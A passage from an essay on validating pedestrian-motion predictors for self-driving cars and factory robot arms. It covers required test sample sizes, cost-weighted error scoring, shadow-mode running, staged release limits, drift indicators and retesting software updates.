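The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, so the team should estimate it in a pilot. At a correlation of 0.01, the required number of encounters would fall from 177,000 to 44,700. The design effect is also conservative for events this rare. Under the beta-binomial, a common model in which the miss rate varies from site to site, about 86,000 error-free encounters would be enough at a correlation of 0.1.

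A fleet of a hundred cars could record even 177,000 crossings by ordinary pedestrians in about five weeks, if each car drove ten hours a day and met five relevant crossings an hour, and if the routes covered enough sites. But if one crossing in 500 involves a wheelchair user, the same fleet would meet ten of those a day and need more than eight years to reach 30,000, even with no allowance for clustering. The company would have to recruit wheelchair users for arranged tests, accept a weaker assurance for them, or have its cars drive more slowly where wheelchair users are likely to be. In any case, it should publish the upper limit it has established for each group.

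Few robot makers could record people at 3,540 workcells. But if the forecast only chooses the arm's route and a separate check prevents contact, a miss rate below one in 100 may be good enough. Showing this takes 300 independent encounters, or 1,770 if the team records 50 at each site, which requires about 36 workcells. Encounters with the same worker, like those at the same site, are not fully independent, so the team should also spread the recordings over as many people as it can.

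Before any training, the team should set aside whole sites for the final test, along with everyone who works there. For a car, these could be entire neighbourhoods. The first test in a new city should use the model unchanged, to show how well it transfers. If the team then trains the model on local recordings, testing it in the neighbourhoods set aside shows whether the training helped beyond the streets where the recordings were made. The team also needs to fix the probability at which the car brakes before it looks at the results. Tuning this threshold on data from the new setting, as Vinkestijn and You did, would overstate the performance of a system submitted for approval.

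### Scoring errors by what they lead to

Average displacement error gives a half-metre error the same weight wherever it occurs, so the programme needs scores tied to what the machine can still do. A car travelling at 30 mph with a half-second response time needs 19.5 m to stop with firm braking at 7 m/s², and about 37 m with gentle braking at 3 m/s². Without braking, it would cover those distances in about 1.5 and 2.7 seconds. A warning is in time if it comes at least 2.7 seconds before the car would reach the person. Between 1.5 and 2.7 seconds, the warning is late because the car has to brake hard. Below 1.5 seconds, it counts as a miss, although braking would still reduce the impact speed.

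If a robot arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop, a forecast must come more than 0.4 seconds ahead to be useful. A forecast that arrives just before the protective stop would trigger is too late for the arm to move smoothly around the person, so the arm halts and the main loss is time.

The table compares two hypothetical predictors over 10,000 encounters, on the assumption that a miss is a thousand times as bad as a needless stop and a late warning is five times as bad as a needless stop.

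| Outcome | Weight | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed crossing | 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| Late warning | 5 | 100 | 20 |
| Needless stop | 1 | 300 | 100 |
| All errors | – | 402 | 126 |
| Weighted cost | – | 2,800 | 6,200 |

Predictor B makes less than a third as many errors, but its weighted error total is more than twice as high. It would be the better choice only if a miss were less than 150 times as bad as a needless stop. The weights are a judgement about how much inconvenience is worth a given reduction in danger, so a company should publish them. The company also needs a separate cap on misses, because otherwise a predictor could offset an extra missed pedestrian by avoiding a thousand needless stops. Needless stops with a vehicle close behind should have a higher weight, because motorcyclists were injured in the Zoox collisions.

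Scoring also requires an independent record of who was present. If the list of encounters comes from the car's own sensors, it omits people the car never detected, and each of them should count as a miss. Roadside cameras or human reviewers can supply an independent record, as could a temporary overhead camera in a workcell.

Calibration needs a separate check at low probabilities, because a car should slow down even when the risk of a serious collision is well below 1%. Suppose the predictor gives each of 10,000 pedestrians a 0.1% chance of stepping out. About 10 should do so, but random variation could easily produce any count from 4 to 17, so the check could miss a predictor whose stated risks are 40% too low. With 100,000 such pedestrians, about 100 should step out. A count of 160 would then be clear evidence that the predictor understates the risk, even if no one had been harmed.

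### Running the predictor silently

Before a new predictor controls anything, it can run in the background on a working machine, making forecasts from live sensor data that the software records while a human driver or the existing system stays in charge. In April 2019 Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described using this "shadow mode" for a network that forecasts whether a car in the next lane will cut in. Tesla ran the network this way in customers' cars, looked at its false alarms and misses, and only later let it influence the driving.

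In a factory, the predictor could run for several weeks beside a robot arm that still relies on its usual protective stop. Engineers could then review every stop the predictor missed and every reach it predicted that never happened. This costs little and puts nobody at extra risk. It also tests the predictor in dust, in poor light and on the night shift, which laboratory recordings often leave out.

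Silent running is still an open-loop test, so it can't show how people would react if the machine acted on the predictions. It can also overstate the accuracy of a car's predictor, because the predictor can use the human driver's speed as a cue, as models tested on PIE probably did. Engineers should therefore separately score the cases in which the driver did not slow down, or repeat the forecasts with the speed hidden from the predictor.

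The most useful cases are those where the new predictor would have made the machine do something different. If the machine would have braked for a pedestrian but the human driver carried on safely, the braking may have been needless or the driver may have been lucky, and a reviewer has to look at the scene to decide which. If the driver braked first, the predictor probably missed something.

### Releasing in stages

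Researchers can observe how people respond to a machine's predictions only when the machine acts on them, so the next step is to release the machine with limits on speed, area or the people present. A car at 20 mph stops in about half the distance it needs at 30 mph, so it doesn't have to predict as far ahead. Low speed also reduces the energy of a collision. A robot arm moving at 0.25 m/s has one-sixteenth of the kinetic energy it would have at 1 m/s.

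The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, already uses a version of this approach. Companies need an exemption to sell or commercially deploy vehicles that do not meet existing safety standards, such as some designs without a steering wheel. NHTSA now grants these exemptions together with an operational authorisation suited to what the system can currently do, and it can widen or change the authorisation later. Its example is a small, low-speed service that expands over time. But an ordinary car fitted with an automated driving system may already meet the standards, in which case the company needs no exemption and the authorisation doesn't apply.

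The EU instead limits each manufacturer to registering 1,500 vehicles of each type per year under its small-series scheme, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law. The EU has decided to lift this limit first for automated valet parking, which makes sense because cars in a car park move slowly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the approval rules in March 2026.

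The small-series limit keeps a faulty design from spreading widely, but it also slows the collection of evidence. The EU rules include a suggested target for market introduction of one death per ten million hours of operation, one of the few published numerical release criteria. Showing that a fleet meets it takes about 30 million hours without a death. If a manufacturer registered 1,500 vehicles at the start of each year and ran each for ten hours a day, reaching that total would take almost three years, and the manufacturer would probably change the software many times in that period. At an average of 20 mph, the fleet would have driven 600 million miles, more than twice Waymo's total by June 2026.

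Deaths are therefore too rare to be used to judge when a service can move to the next stage. Missed and late warnings are a more practical measure because they are much more common. A city might let a service start at 20 mph, away from schools at drop-off time, and allow 30 mph once the cars have met 30,000 crossings without a dangerous miss. A forecast that is early enough at 20 mph may be too late at 30, so the team should rescore the recorded forecasts against the longer stopping distance before the limit is raised. A factory could begin with experienced staff and a slow robot arm, then raise the speed, then admit newcomers and the night shift.

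The company should write down the conditions for each stage in advance, including what would send it back to an earlier one. Otherwise a manager under pressure to expand can find a reason to dismiss the latest near miss. The company can go back a stage without shutting down the service. Waymo, for example, restricted its freeway driving in 2026 while it worked on the construction-zone fault.

### Watching for change and retesting updates

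A predictor that worked at release can get worse without any change to its software, because a new factory layout or the spread of electric scooters changes how people move. UL 4600 addresses this with safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds. Crossing a threshold means that a claim in the safety case may be false. For example, if the safety case assumes that pedestrians stay within the forecast region 90% of the time, the indicator is how often they leave it.

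Suppose a fleet checks 1,000 forecasts a week and 130 people leave the predicted region instead of the expected 100. If the forecasts were independent, the weekly count would usually stay within about 19 of 100, so 130 would be a clear warning. But if they came from 20 sites with 50 forecasts each, and the correlation within sites was again 0.1, the count would usually stay within about 46 of 100, and 130 could easily be chance. A company that ignores clustering will investigate false alarms and may start to ignore the indicator. Spreading the checks over more sites, or looking for a rise that lasts several weeks, would work better.

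Indicators like this give earlier warning than crash reports, which come only after a crash. Crash reports are still useful. Between June and December 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems. By July 2026, its work with companies on these and on driver-assistance crashes had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls.

EU rules require an automated car to record collisions, emergency manoeuvres, failures and some lane changes, along with the software version at the time, but not what the car had forecast. Investigators could see that a car braked hard but not whether it had predicted that the pedestrian would wait. Storing a few seconds of forecasts before each emergency manoeuvre would provide this information and add little data. The US investigation of the Tempe crash was so informative because investigators had this kind of record.

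Updates are a larger problem, because companies release software far more often than they could repeat a trial with 177,000 encounters. Waymo's school-bus fault and the Cruise bus crash both followed a new release. Companies could replay the stored encounters through the old and new versions and review only those where the forecasts differ enough to change what the car would do. If that happens in 0.5% of encounters, reviewers would have 885 cases. Companies could then run the new version for a few days without letting it control the cars, and release it to part of the fleet before the rest.

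The stored test becomes less useful over time because engineers fix each case that fails. Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash had this weakness. Replacing a fifth of the sites each year would keep part of the test new. In a workcell, the company should also record the same people again after several months, because workers who are used to a robot pause less than the newcomers in the original recordings.

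### Objections and replies

Cost is the most obvious objection. Reviewing 177,000 encounters at a minute each would take 2,950 hours, or less than two years' work for one person. A company running a fleet of driverless taxis can afford that. A small robot maker could not pay to record people at thousands of factories, but it would need only a few dozen if its robots had a separate protective stop.

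Privacy is harder to protect because the programme records people who have not agreed to it, and an employer could use recordings from a workcell to check how fast individuals work. Storing joint positions instead of video would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the way a person moves can identify them. Checking results by age or disability also requires sensitive labels. Reviewers could add these from the images, pass on only the totals and then delete the images. EU rules forbid a car to weigh lives by personal characteristics when it can't avoid endangering someone, but that is different from measuring whether it fails to detect children more often than adults, which would otherwise go unnoticed.

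Some events are too rare or too dangerous to sample. A test programme cannot ethically wait for 30,000 children to run out from behind parked cars. Track tests with moving dummies can check the braking, and simulation can vary the timing, but neither can measure how often children run out on a given street. It is more sensible to limit the vehicle's speed where this could happen than to claim that the predictor can handle it.

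Companies may also object that test results would reveal trade secrets. An outside body could keep the recordings from the held-out sites, run the company's software on them without seeing how it works, and publish only the number of encounters and errors for each group. Waymo already publishes its mileage and crashes by city, apparently without giving its rivals much advantage. Safety cases under the UN rules go to regulators, who can demand audits and further tests, but a regulator that sees only evidence the company chose may not know which audits or tests to demand.

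The most serious objection is that delay leads to deaths. Waymo estimates that its cars had about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have had. If a new city delayed a similar service for six months, and its cars would have driven ten million miles in that time, about 31 more injury crashes would happen. Using the lower human crash rates that Teoh and colleagues found would reduce that number, but the delay would still lead to more injuries.

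This is a good argument for letting Waymo into another American city quickly, because it has a long record in similar places, but not for letting in a company without such a record. The open-source system Autoware did far worse than human drivers in tests, and a city can't tell which kind of system it is getting until somebody tests it. The programme need not cause much delay. The company can do the silent running while it maps the streets, and a service that starts at 20 mph can carry passengers while it records the crossings it needs to go faster.
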